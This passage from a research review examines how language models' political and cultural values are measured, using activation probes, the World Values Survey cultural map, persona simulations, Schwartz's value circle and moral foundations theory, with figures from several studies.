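The experiment needs controls, because pushing activations hard in any direction can change a model's answers. Random directions of the same length would measure this effect. A topic-only direction, such as the difference between activations on neutral statements about taxes and about abortion, would show whether changing the topic alone has an effect. The test statements should also include unusual combinations, such as support for both higher taxes and an abortion ban, because one axis and two correlated axes give similar results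 for typical partisans.

None of the studies above ran the whole experiment. Kim and colleagues steered nine issues with one direction, but they learned it from politicians whose names are associated with positions on every issue. Hu and colleagues learned a separate direction for each subject, but they tested each probe on all four subjects, including the one it was trained on, and their steering examples don't measure how one subject's direction affects the others. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered one issue while measuring another, but only for one pair of social issues. Because probing requires access to activations, all of these studies used open models. Those models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

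### Representing the spectrum without taking a side

A probe's reading may not reflect the model's own view, because a model needs to represent both sides to predict what each will write. Kim and colleagues tracked a probe's reading word by word through Mistral's essay on immigration. The reading was liberal where the essay described the benefits and conservative where it described opponents' concerns. The essay was reporting both sides, so neither reading reflected the model's own position.

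Averaging the readings doesn't solve the problem. Each model wrote 90 essays on divisive topics without steering, and the average reading was slightly conservative for all three (about 0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.14 for Mistral, on the scale from −1 to 1). Yet when the models completed sentences beginning "I believe that", also without steering, GPT-4o rated all three as leaning liberal on average. The difference in tasks could explain this, but the probe's zero point also comes from prompts about politicians, so it may not mark the political centre in an essay.

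Activations can also contain political information that a model's answers don't use. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64% of the time. The probe's scores separated the two parties well enough to allow roughly 83% accuracy.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses Tam's direction to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained as an assistant. It tests 84 prompts, on topics from abortion to cooking a steak, and concludes that the additional training leaves the partisan structure intact. Training could therefore make a model's answers more neutral without removing its representation of the two sides.

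Hu and colleagues found a related difference between layers when they asked Mistral about the social impact of taxing the rich. Under rightward steering, "negative" was a leading candidate for the next word until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, as in "this is a subjective question". They describe "negative" as the model's internal intention. But the middle layers may only compute one possible answer, and later layers may determine whether the model gives an opinion at all.

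## Can cross-national value surveys serve as the yardstick?

Cross-national surveys can show whether a model's average answers resemble those of people in a particular country. They can also show how people's opinions correlate, but only if researchers analyze individual respondents' answers. Most comparisons with language models instead use a two-dimensional map of country averages, whose structure describes individuals much less well than it describes countries.

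The World Values Survey is a series of national surveys on religion, family, politics and well-being that began in 1981. Every five to ten years, its researchers question a representative sample of each country's population on largely the same subjects. Its best-known product is a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion and authority. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom, trust and tolerance. The World Values Survey Association even claims in *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions.

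### From ten answers to two coordinates

The map uses only ten items, five for each axis. For each item, the table gives the answer that counts towards the traditional or survival end, and the correlation between countries' average answers and their positions on the axis. The figures come from *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables, and cover 65 societies in the 1990s.

| Axis | Answer | Correlation across countries |
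|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in my life | 0.91 |
| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Traditional | I am proud of my nationality | 0.78 |
| Traditional | More respect for authority would be good | 0.72 |
| Survival | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say | 0.86 |
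| Survival | I am not very happy | 0.81 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Survival | I have not signed a petition and would not | 0.77 |
| Survival | You have to be careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 sets of answers, combining the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They standardised the ten items and ran a principal component analysis on individual respondents. They then applied a varimax rotation, which turns the two components, keeping them at right angles, until each item weighs heavily on one and lightly on the other. The rotation doesn't change how much variance the two components explain together. A standard formula converts each person's scores into map coordinates:

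self-expression = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

secular = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Someone who gives the average answer to every question scores 0 on both components, so their coordinates are (0.38, −0.01). Tao and colleagues averaged the coordinates within each country for each survey year, then averaged across years to get positions for 107 countries and territories.

To place a model, they asked it the same ten questions, standardised its answers with the human means and standard deviations, and applied the human weights and the same formula. The axes are therefore fixed before the model answers, as they were when Phan and colleagues projected models onto axes derived from simulated politicians.

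### Is GPT-4o Finnish?

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that all of them expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models scored similarly on self-expression but differed more on the secular axis.

The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o has Finnish values. When the researchers told it to answer as an average person from Finland, its answers were 2.43 units from Finland's actual position, much further away than without that instruction. The same kind of instruction reduced the distance for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. Across all countries, naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but brought it closer in only 71% of them.

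The default answers are also hard to interpret because the models were prompted to answer as "an average human being" or in a similar role. A model that accurately described the average respondent would land near the centre of the map. GPT-4o's position near Finland could reflect liberal values of its own or an inaccurate representation of the average human as a liberal northern European.

Models can also look more extreme than any country because a country's position is an average of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted. The country's average is 60%, but a model that always gives the most common answer counts as 100% trusting. A model that gives the country's most common answer to all ten questions can end up at a much more extreme position than the country itself. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026)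 tested 12 models and found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini always rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose 10.

### One developer, opposite ends of the map

The map can reveal differences that a left–right scale would hide. In June 2026 *The Economist* placed 25 models on it under the title "Godless hippies". According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), most fell in the self-expression half, but two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. A developer's nationality was a poor guide to a model's position. R1 was almost in the same place as GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was close to Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

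Nguyen and Ahmad found similar gaps within families of models. The table shows a selection of their results.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |

The two GPT models are 3.1 units apart, and the two Qwen models are 4.8 units apart. These distances can't be compared directly with Tao and colleagues' because Nguyen and Ahmad ran their component analysis on country averages. Country averages vary less than individuals do, so the same difference in answers covers more units on their map than on Tao and colleagues'.

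If models differed only along a single liberal–conservative axis, the more secular ones should also score higher on self-expression. Across the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, the two scores instead have a negative correlation of about −0.62. This is evidence against a single axis, although the correlation is just short of statistical significance and seven of the ten models are small open models.

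Prompt wording accounts for some of the gaps. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad summarised this instability for each model and question with a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeated answers + variation between prompts) / variation between models

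All three terms are standard deviations. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, so in those cases the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on homosexuality differed from its answer to the reference prompt in 25 of the 29 other versions. High ratios make the models' exact coordinates doubtful, but they don't undermine the finding that every model that could be placed was in the self-expressive half, since the ratio can be high simply because the models agree with one another.

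The map's cultural zones may not carry over to models either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models' political neutrality across 16 prompt languages and 14 topics, then grouped languages that produced similar results. The groups barely matched a standard division of the world into civilisations. Across 330 versions of the analysis, the median score was 0.03 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

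### What "left" means on the map

The familiar political left does not match one end of either axis. Across the 65 societies in *World Value Survey Data*, people in more traditional countries tended to place themselves further right (a correlation of 0.58). But people in countries with stronger survival values tended to show more support for state ownership of business (0.74) and for government responsibility for people's welfare. Left-wing economic attitudes therefore go with survival values, while tolerance of homosexuality goes with self-expression values.

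This resembles the contrast between protection and freedom that Malka and colleagues found within many countries. It also shows how the map can mislead anyone who uses it to guess a model's politics. Countries high in self-expression tend to be less favourable to state ownership, but language models combine self-expression with left-leaning answers on government spending and welfare, at least compared with the American voters in Aldahoul and colleagues' study.

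### Countries are simpler than people

The two axes describe differences between countries much better than differences between individuals. In Tao and colleagues' analysis of individuals, the two components explain 39% of the variation in the ten items, but two components would explain about 20% even if the items were unrelated. The country-level correlations in the table of items imply that the two axes explain at least 62% of the variation between countries, even if each item is related to only one axis.

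Averaging makes this difference possible. Suppose that differences between countries account for 20% of the variance in the answers to each of two questions. The country averages have a correlation of 0.8, but within each country the correlation is only 0.05. Across all individuals, the correlation is then:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

A researcher who plots countries sees a strong relationship, but one who plots people sees a weak one. Neither has made a mistake.

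The contrast is even larger in real survey answers. The survival axis correlates at 0.78 with rejecting homosexuality and at 0.74 with supporting state ownership. If the axis were the only link between these two attitudes, their country averages would correlate at about 0.58. Within countries, Malka and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.02 between conservative sexual morality and support for state ownership. Conservatism about sex therefore helps a lot in predicting a country's economic attitudes, but hardly at all in predicting an individual's.

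Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, defend the use of national averages. They accept that a relationship between countries need not hold between individuals, but point out that the same is true of income per head, which nobody considers illegitimate. Countries' scores are also very stable from one wave of the survey to the next, correlating at 0.95 on the survival axis and 0.92 on the traditional axis.

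They also argue that nationality predicts these values far better than education, income or sex does. The share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98% across countries. However, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. The studies cover different sets of values, and differences between countries are likely to be largest on questions chosen because they separate countries, as the map's ten items were.

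Inglehart and Welzel's argument justifies using the map to describe countries, but not using its two axes to describe the structure of one person's or one model's opinions.

### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Comparing averages also assumes that people with the same values answer the questions the same way in every country. Survey researchers call this measurement equivalence or invariance and test it in stages. Configural invariance means the same items belong to the same factors in every country. Metric invariance means the items also have the same loadings, so a given difference in the underlying value produces the same difference in answers. Comparing averages requires the stricter condition that people with the same underlying value give the same average answer in every country.

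People in different countries can give the same survey answer about signing petitions for different reasons. In a democracy, someone who says they would never sign one may have little interest in self-expression. Under a government that punishes signatories, someone who cares deeply about free speech may say the same.

According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that the World Values Survey's value orientations lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, the survey items don't form the same dimensions in every country, which is a more basic problem than a few mistranslated questions.

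Inglehart and Welzel had already answered such doubts in general terms in 2010. They argue that modernisation changes beliefs in similar ways in very different societies. Specific religious beliefs vary enormously, for example, but people who consider religion important differ in consistent ways from those who don't. They also compared the survey with a separate project, the European Social Survey. In 22 countries, the shares of people who never or practically never attend religious services correlated at 0.97 between the two surveys, and answers about prayer at 0.91.

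This agreement shows that the surveys measure national averages reliably, but not that the questions are equivalent. If people in one country misunderstood a question, they would probably misunderstand it in both surveys. Inglehart and Welzel's better evidence is that the national scores correlate strongly with other facts about countries, such as how democratic they are. A score can help predict democracy even if its five items don't form one dimension among the citizens of every country.

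That defence doesn't help much with language models. Nobody has shown that a model's self-expression score predicts how it behaves when it writes an essay or advises a user, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that it does. Models are also another group for which the questions might mean something different. Testing that would require checking whether the ten items have the same loadings across models as across people, which needs far more than a few dozen models.

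### What ten questions leave out

None of the map's ten items concerns taxes, welfare, immigration or climate change. A model could switch from socialist to free-market economics without moving on the map, provided its answers on religion, trust and the other subjects stayed the same. Tao and colleagues describe the models' bias towards self-expression as including environmental protection and gender equality, but they infer this from how those attitudes vary between countries and didn't ask the models about either.

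Inglehart and Welzel respond to this kind of objection by saying that the axes are linked to many other attitudes and that researchers get similar results with different combinations of items. This is true of countries, but it is an open question for models, and the models' economic views suggest that it may not be true of them.

Several items also assume that the respondent has a human life. A model has no nationality to be proud of, has never had to decide whether to sign a petition, and may have no happiness to rate. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic speakers, always refused the question about national pride, and Llama 3.1 8B always refused those on homosexuality and abortion, so neither model could be placed on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the refusals to safety training, but the question about national pride is also hard to answer for someone described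 only as a human being.

Giving the model a nationality solves that problem, but then its answers show how it portrays people from that country. Researchers can directly test how good the portrayal is, because the survey contains real people's answers to hundreds of questions beyond the ten.

### Right averages, wrong correlations

A simulated population can match people's average answers and still get the relationships between those answers wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of match with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to represent ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women, older people and conservatives.

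Williams and colleagues compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT. Other researchers had built OpinionGPT by fine-tuning versions of the same model on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. Williams and colleagues collected 500 answers to each question from every version.

To compare the structure, they left out 18 questions whose answers have no order and calculated each group's average on the remaining 175. They then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups, which gave one correlation matrix for the real groups and one for each method. They measured how closely the entries in each simulated matrix matched those in the human one, using a correlation and the root-mean-square error. They repeated the comparison with the questions combined into 12 topics.

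| Compared with the human matrix | Match, questions | Typical error, questions | Match, topics | Typical error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

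Two halves of the human sample matched each other almost perfectly, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning came close to that. Fine-tuning brought answers to individual questions closer to the real ones than prompting did for eight of the ten groups, but it reproduced the pattern of correlations less well. Researchers who checked only the averages would therefore have chosen fine-tuning, despite its less accurate correlations.

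The test concerns groups, though, and the structure of group averages is very different from that of individual opinions. The shuffled data make it possible to estimate how different. With ten groups, shuffling leaves chance correlations with a typical size of 1/3. The squared error of the shuffled version should therefore equal the mean squared human correlation plus 1/9:

0.849² = mean squared human correlation + 1/9

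Across these ten averages, the typical correlation between two questions is about 0.78 and the participation ratio for all 175 questions is about 1.6, so human values appear almost one-dimensional. But among individual Europeans in Suchecki and Florès's data, the typical correlation between attitudes was 0.20. Large regional differences, such as those between Germany and the Middle East, probably dominate the group averages and affect many questions at once.

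A model could therefore fail Williams and colleagues' test by misjudging how Germans differ from people in the Middle East, and passing it wouldn't show that the model knows which opinions individuals combine. Williams and colleagues note that simulating complete questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, would allow comparisons between individual respondents. They also tested only one small model. Huang and colleagues successfully trained models on complete questionnaires, which suggests that poor correlations are not inevitable.

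### Personas made from survey answers

The ten items may be more useful for describing a person than for drawing a map. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real participants' answers to these items into short descriptions of each person's values. They then gave the descriptions to 12 models and asked them other questions from the survey. The study covered the United Kingdom and nine countries chosen from the outer edge of the map, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden.

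In most combinations of model and country, the value descriptions predicted the country's average answers better than asking for a typical human, naming the country, or describing people by characteristics such as age and education. The improvements were largest for countries that probably appear least in training text, such as Ghana. Adding the country's name to the value descriptions made little further difference, so the descriptions already contained much of the information that a nationality provides.

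These results support the claim that the ten items are related to many other attitudes. However, the method needs recent survey answers from the country it simulates, so it can fill in missing questions but can't replace the survey.

The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the probability p of each answer r:

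new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

T is the temperature, and the researchers choose β so that the average does not change. For example, suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%. Its average is 3.84 and its variance is 0.47. A temperature of 2 alone would lower the average to 3.58. With β included, the average remains 3.84 and the variance rises to 0.91.

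This adjustment brought the spread of answers to each question much closer to the spread among humans. But it treats each question separately, so it adds no information about which answers tend to occur together. If researchers then draw a persona's answers independently, the extra variation will weaken the correlations between questions, as higher temperatures did in Bang and colleagues' simulations. Abels and colleagues measured averages and variances, so their results don't show whether the simulated people hold realistic combinations of opinions.

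### Fifty thousand Europeans

Country averages also hide which people within a country a model resembles. Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with all 50,116 participants in the 2023 and 2024 European Social Survey, the latest they could use. The survey covers 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers gave the models no character to play, asked each question 20 times, and used each model's most common answer.

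They scored the agreement between a person and a model on each question, then averaged the scores:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of answer options)

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Agreement was generally higher for people with more education and income, and lower for religious people, especially Muslims. The largest gap between countries was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria, or just under half a point on a five-point question. That was larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic. Adjusting the national samples to have similar social compositions barely changed the differences between countries.

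Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's agreement with a model, depending on the model. This was at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, so each explains some variation that the other doesn't. On the survey's 21 questions about personal values, based on Schwartz's theory, country mattered much less for most models. Nationality may therefore affect people's opinions on current issues more than their general priorities.

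A model can get a high agreement score by choosing middle options, even if it doesn't share people's views. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chooses the middle option scores 0.76, while one that always chooses an extreme scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest averages, both tended to choose middle options. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups' more extreme answers could explain their results. They concluded that this didn't explain the main patterns, though it may have contributed to some.

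The score also ignores direction. A person at 1 and a person at 5 get the same agreement score with a model at 3, although they disagree completely with each other. Two models could therefore have identical agreement scores with everyone in a sample even if one model's answers to different questions were related differently from the other's. The study measures the models' position, meaning whose answers are closest to theirs.

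### Which uses are sound?

National averages are a reasonable standard for specific claims, such as that a model's answers about religion are closer to those of Swedes than of Jordanians. Such comparisons work best one question at a time, with the survey's original wording, several versions of the instructions and a count of refusals. Simulated national averages are also worth testing against real ones, but a good match is not evidence about individuals. A model that is accurate for one period may also be inaccurate for another. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed models' portrayals of countries on the map for successive waves of the survey, and concluded that the models represented differences between countries better than changes within them.

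Like the Political Compass, the map always produces two scores, so it can't show how many dimensions a model's values have. The surveys' individual answers are more useful for this. Researchers can give simulated people the same questions as real ones and compare the correlation matrices, participation ratios and first components of their answers. Suchecki and Florès did this with the European Social Survey and found about five effective dimensions in the simulated answers, compared with nearly ten in the real ones.

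They pooled people from many countries, which mixes differences between countries with differences between people. Repeating the analysis within each country would separate the two. Questions would also not need to mean the same thing in every country, because each simulated population would be compared only with real people from the same country. The differences between real countries could set the margin of error. Suppose the correlations among simulated Swedes differed from those among real Swedes more than the correlations among real Norwegians did. The model would then be a worse guide to the structure of Swedish opinion than a survey of Norway.

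## Do other theories of human values fit models better?

Researchers have compared language models with several theories that describe more than a left–right axis, but they haven't shown that any human theory captures how a model's own answers relate to one another. Most of this work uses Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Models reproduce the circle well when a prompt tells them which value to emphasise. However, much of the circle also follows from the meanings of the questionnaire's words, so a model could produce it without having stable values of its own.

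### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals, such as safety or independence, that guide people's choices in many situations. His 1992 theory has ten values, and a 2012 version divides them into 19. The table lists the four main groups in order around the circle.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
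| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (towards people close to you), universalism (towards everyone and nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between stimulation and achievement. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Opposite values conflict, so someone who puts a lot of weight on independence, for example, usually puts less on conformity.

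The current questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the 19 values, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating. They then correlate the values across respondents and use multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map. In data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the map is roughly a circle with the values in the expected order.

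A model whose answers form the circle has at least two dimensions of values. Suppose the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 at the same point, 0 a quarter of the way round and −1 on the opposite side. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, the participation ratio is then 2, however many values there are. If they all followed one axis, they would fall on two opposite points and the ratio would be 1. The model's political answers could still follow a single axis, because the questionnaire has no questions about taxes or abortion.

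### Which prompts produce the circle?

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They used five prompts at two temperatures and ran each combination 300 times. The models answered all 57 items in one request.

The researchers compared each resulting map with the human one using Procrustes analysis, which shifts and rotates one map until it fits the other as closely as possible. The distance between the maps is the sum of the squared gaps that remain. The table summarises the results across models and temperatures.

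| Prompt | Range of distances | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a person who emphasises a stated value | 0.10–0.23 | 0.14 |
| Answer as an invented person, described in two or three sentences | 0.22–0.58 | 0.35 |
| Answer as someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 | 0.38 |
| Answer as someone with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 | 0.42 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 | 0.69 |

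Even unrelated maps match slightly after the best rotation. If the analysis also resizes both maps to a common scale, as the usual software does, the expected match between two unrelated maps of n points is about:

1.5 / (n − 1)

For 19 values, this is 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of 0.92. With only the questionnaire, GPT-4's distances were 0.92 and 0.88, so its map was about as far from the human one as a random map would be.

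Rozen and colleagues conclude that models aren't individuals with coherent value priorities. The plain questionnaire provides weak evidence for this, because repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance.

The other prompts create a population of simulated people. With these prompts, models reproduced the values' order of importance more easily than the correlations between them. When Gemini Pro received only names at a temperature of zero, its ranking of the 19 values had a correlation of about 0.84 with the human ranking. It put benevolence and universalism near the top and power at the bottom, as people do. But its map of the values was at a distance of 0.71 from the human map.

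Naming a value works so well because the model adjusts all its other answers to match. Rozen and colleagues found that the named value scores highest, its neighbours on the circle also score high, and values on the opposite side score lowest. Plotted by position on the circle, the scores roughly follow a sine wave.

This pattern alone is enough to produce the circle. Suppose the prompt names a value at angle φ, and the model scores a value at angle θ as cos(θ − φ). If the prompts cover the circle evenly, the correlation between the scores for two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is:

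correlation = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

This is the formula for a perfect circle. The model only needs each value's similarity to the one in the prompt. Names and occupations are a harder test because the model must infer a set of priorities from unrelated details.

Rozen and colleagues didn't measure the distance between two samples of real people, so it is unclear whether even the best result, 0.10, is as close as a second human sample would be.

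### A circle in the activations?

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure inside three small Qwen and Llama models. They collected 26,334 user requests that touched on Schwartz's ten values. The models answered them with no special instruction and then with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activation for answers that didn't express it from the average for answers that did. This gave one direction with the instruction and one without.

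For each value, they then calculated a shared axis (the direction the two versions have in common) and a difference axis (the contrast between them). In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components account for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. That puts the participation ratio between about 2.1 and 3.7, so the shared axes don't reduce to one dimension. Values from the same group tend to lie near each other. The difference axes show no such arrangement, and their first two components explain much less of the variance.

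Two components can explain a high share of the variance even if the values don't form a circle, since a few scattered clusters would also fit on a flat map. Han and colleagues tested for a circle by fitting the arrangement of values to Schwartz's theoretical one. In this table, 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions |
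|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chance formula gives a match of 0.5 for four points, so a match of 0.6 or 0.7 for the four groups is not far above chance. For ten values the formula gives 0.17, which is also what Han and colleagues found when they shuffled the values' labels. The shared axes matched better than the shuffled labels in all three models, but on the ten values they were clearly better than random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. These results support a rough grouping of related values in that model and are weak evidence for a full circle in the other two.

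### Does the circle come from the words?

Much of the circle can be found in the questionnaire's wording alone. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) computed an embedding for each of the 57 descriptions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers used the embeddings to measure how similar the 19 values were to one another, without asking the models for opinions or having them play characters.

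The initial similarities didn't show which values conflict, because all the descriptions share the same style and most of their grammar. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one. This is the same operation as subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings, with each number in the embedding treated as a respondent, so it gives the embeddings no advantage over survey data.

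With the best embedding model, the similarities for the 171 pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with the human correlations, explaining 55% of the variation. The embeddings also produced a circular map. After Pellert and colleagues rotated it to fit the human map, the horizontal coordinates had a similarity of 0.88 and the vertical ones 0.82. If both maps are about as wide as they are tall, this is equivalent to a distance of about 0.28 on the scale Rozen and colleagues used. The wording alone therefore matches the human map better than most of the simulated populations created from names, demographic details or invented people did.

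The circle is weak evidence of a model's values, because a model that understands "independence" and "obeying rules" can work out that they conflict. The internal directions have the same problem. Answers that express benevolence and answers that express universalism both mention helping people, so their activations would be similar even if the model had no stable preference for either.

The objection has limits. Embedding models learn from text that people wrote, so their embeddings may reflect which values people tend to hold together as well as what the words mean. The questionnaire is also available online, and their training data may include it alongside explanations of the theory. If wording shapes the models' answers, it may also shape people's, and the human circle would then partly reflect language. The embeddings also leave 45% of the variation in the human correlations unexplained.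 Some of that is probably measurement error, but some may reflect how people actually combine values.

A better test would measure agreement that wording can't explain. Suppose a model's pattern of correlations between values correlates at 0.9 with the embedding similarities, which correlate at 0.74 with the human pattern. If wording is the only link between the model and people, the model and human patterns should correlate at about 0.9 × 0.74, or 0.67. A much higher figure would show that the model's pattern reflects something about people beyond the wording, although the model still might not have the same values.

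Evidence about the model's own values has to come from what it does by default. Researchers could train a model on examples that favour independence without using any value words, then test whether it becomes less willing to go along with a group in unrelated tasks. The theory predicts the largest fall for values on the opposite side of the circle and almost no change for values a quarter of the way round. Han and colleagues have one result of this kind from text-based games, where adding the power direction to a model's activations made it seek power more and adding the benevolence direction made it seek power less. A full test would measure how steering each value changes behaviour related to all the others.

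### Scoring an existing survey

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, applying Schwartz's ten values to 242 existing items from the World Values Survey. This let them compare 106 models with about 95,000 people. For each value, they marked every item as counting for it, against it or neither, then added up the answers. The models answered every item in 625 imagined situations.

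Most models fell close together, at or beyond the edge of the human range. The average person was 0.53 units from the human mean, compared with 0.98 for the leading closed models and 0.75 for a selection of open ones. Nine of the twelve closed models scored highest on stimulation.

These scores may not measure Schwartz's values. Power is the average person's second-highest value on the new scores, but the two types of power come last of the 19 values on Schwartz's own questionnaire. Some scores also seem to depend on very few questions. Stimulation, the models' most distinctive value, may be measured by only two. When Zhang and colleagues retrained or prompted two small models, the stimulation score always changed by a multiple of 0.125, as it would if it averaged two five-point questions.

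The method is even less suitable for testing the circle, because one item can count towards several values. Suppose two scores each add up the answers to ten unrelated questions, four of which they share. Their correlation will be 0.4, or −0.4 if the shared questions count in opposite directions. The scoring scheme could therefore make values appear compatible or conflicting even when the answers to different questions are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the scores to compare positions, which avoids this problem but doesn't show how the models' values are structured.

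### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. The theory therefore predicts that care and fairness will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another.

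In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly.

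That is a liberal position, but the correlations only partly match the theory. Models that rated disloyalty harshly also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity harshly. However, care was strongly correlated with authority and sanctity but not with fairness. Kirgis suggests that care is linked to authority and sanctity because all the developers train their models to avoid toxic content. A general tendency to give severe ratings could also link care with authority, but it should have linked care with fairness too.

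In a principal component analysis, the models differed most on loyalty. The second component separated models that stressed sanctity from those that stressed fairness and liberty. If one liberal–conservative axis explained the differences, loyalty and sanctity would fall on the same component, opposite care and fairness.

The loyalty component is weaker evidence of structure than it seems. Kirgis didn't standardise the ratings, so a concern on which models vary a lot can form its own component even if it is unrelated to the other concerns. For example, if six concerns are unrelated, and loyalty has a variance of 3 while the other five each have a variance of 1, loyalty alone is the first component and accounts for 37.5% of the total variance. OpenAI's models, which make up six of the 21, also gave disloyalty particularly low ratings, so one company may account for much of this component.

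A company's larger and more capable models were generally further from the American average than its smaller ones, with less emphasis on loyalty and authority. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage. If that is right, the change comes from a specific training goal and needn't affect the models' views on taxes or immigration. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

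### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort makes respondents rank statements against each other, so they can't agree with everything. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's values. Participants placed them in nine columns from −4 to +4, with room for only eight statements in each end column. Everyone's ratings have the same average and spread, so the habit of agreeing, which can create a false axis in an ordinary questionnaire, has no effect.

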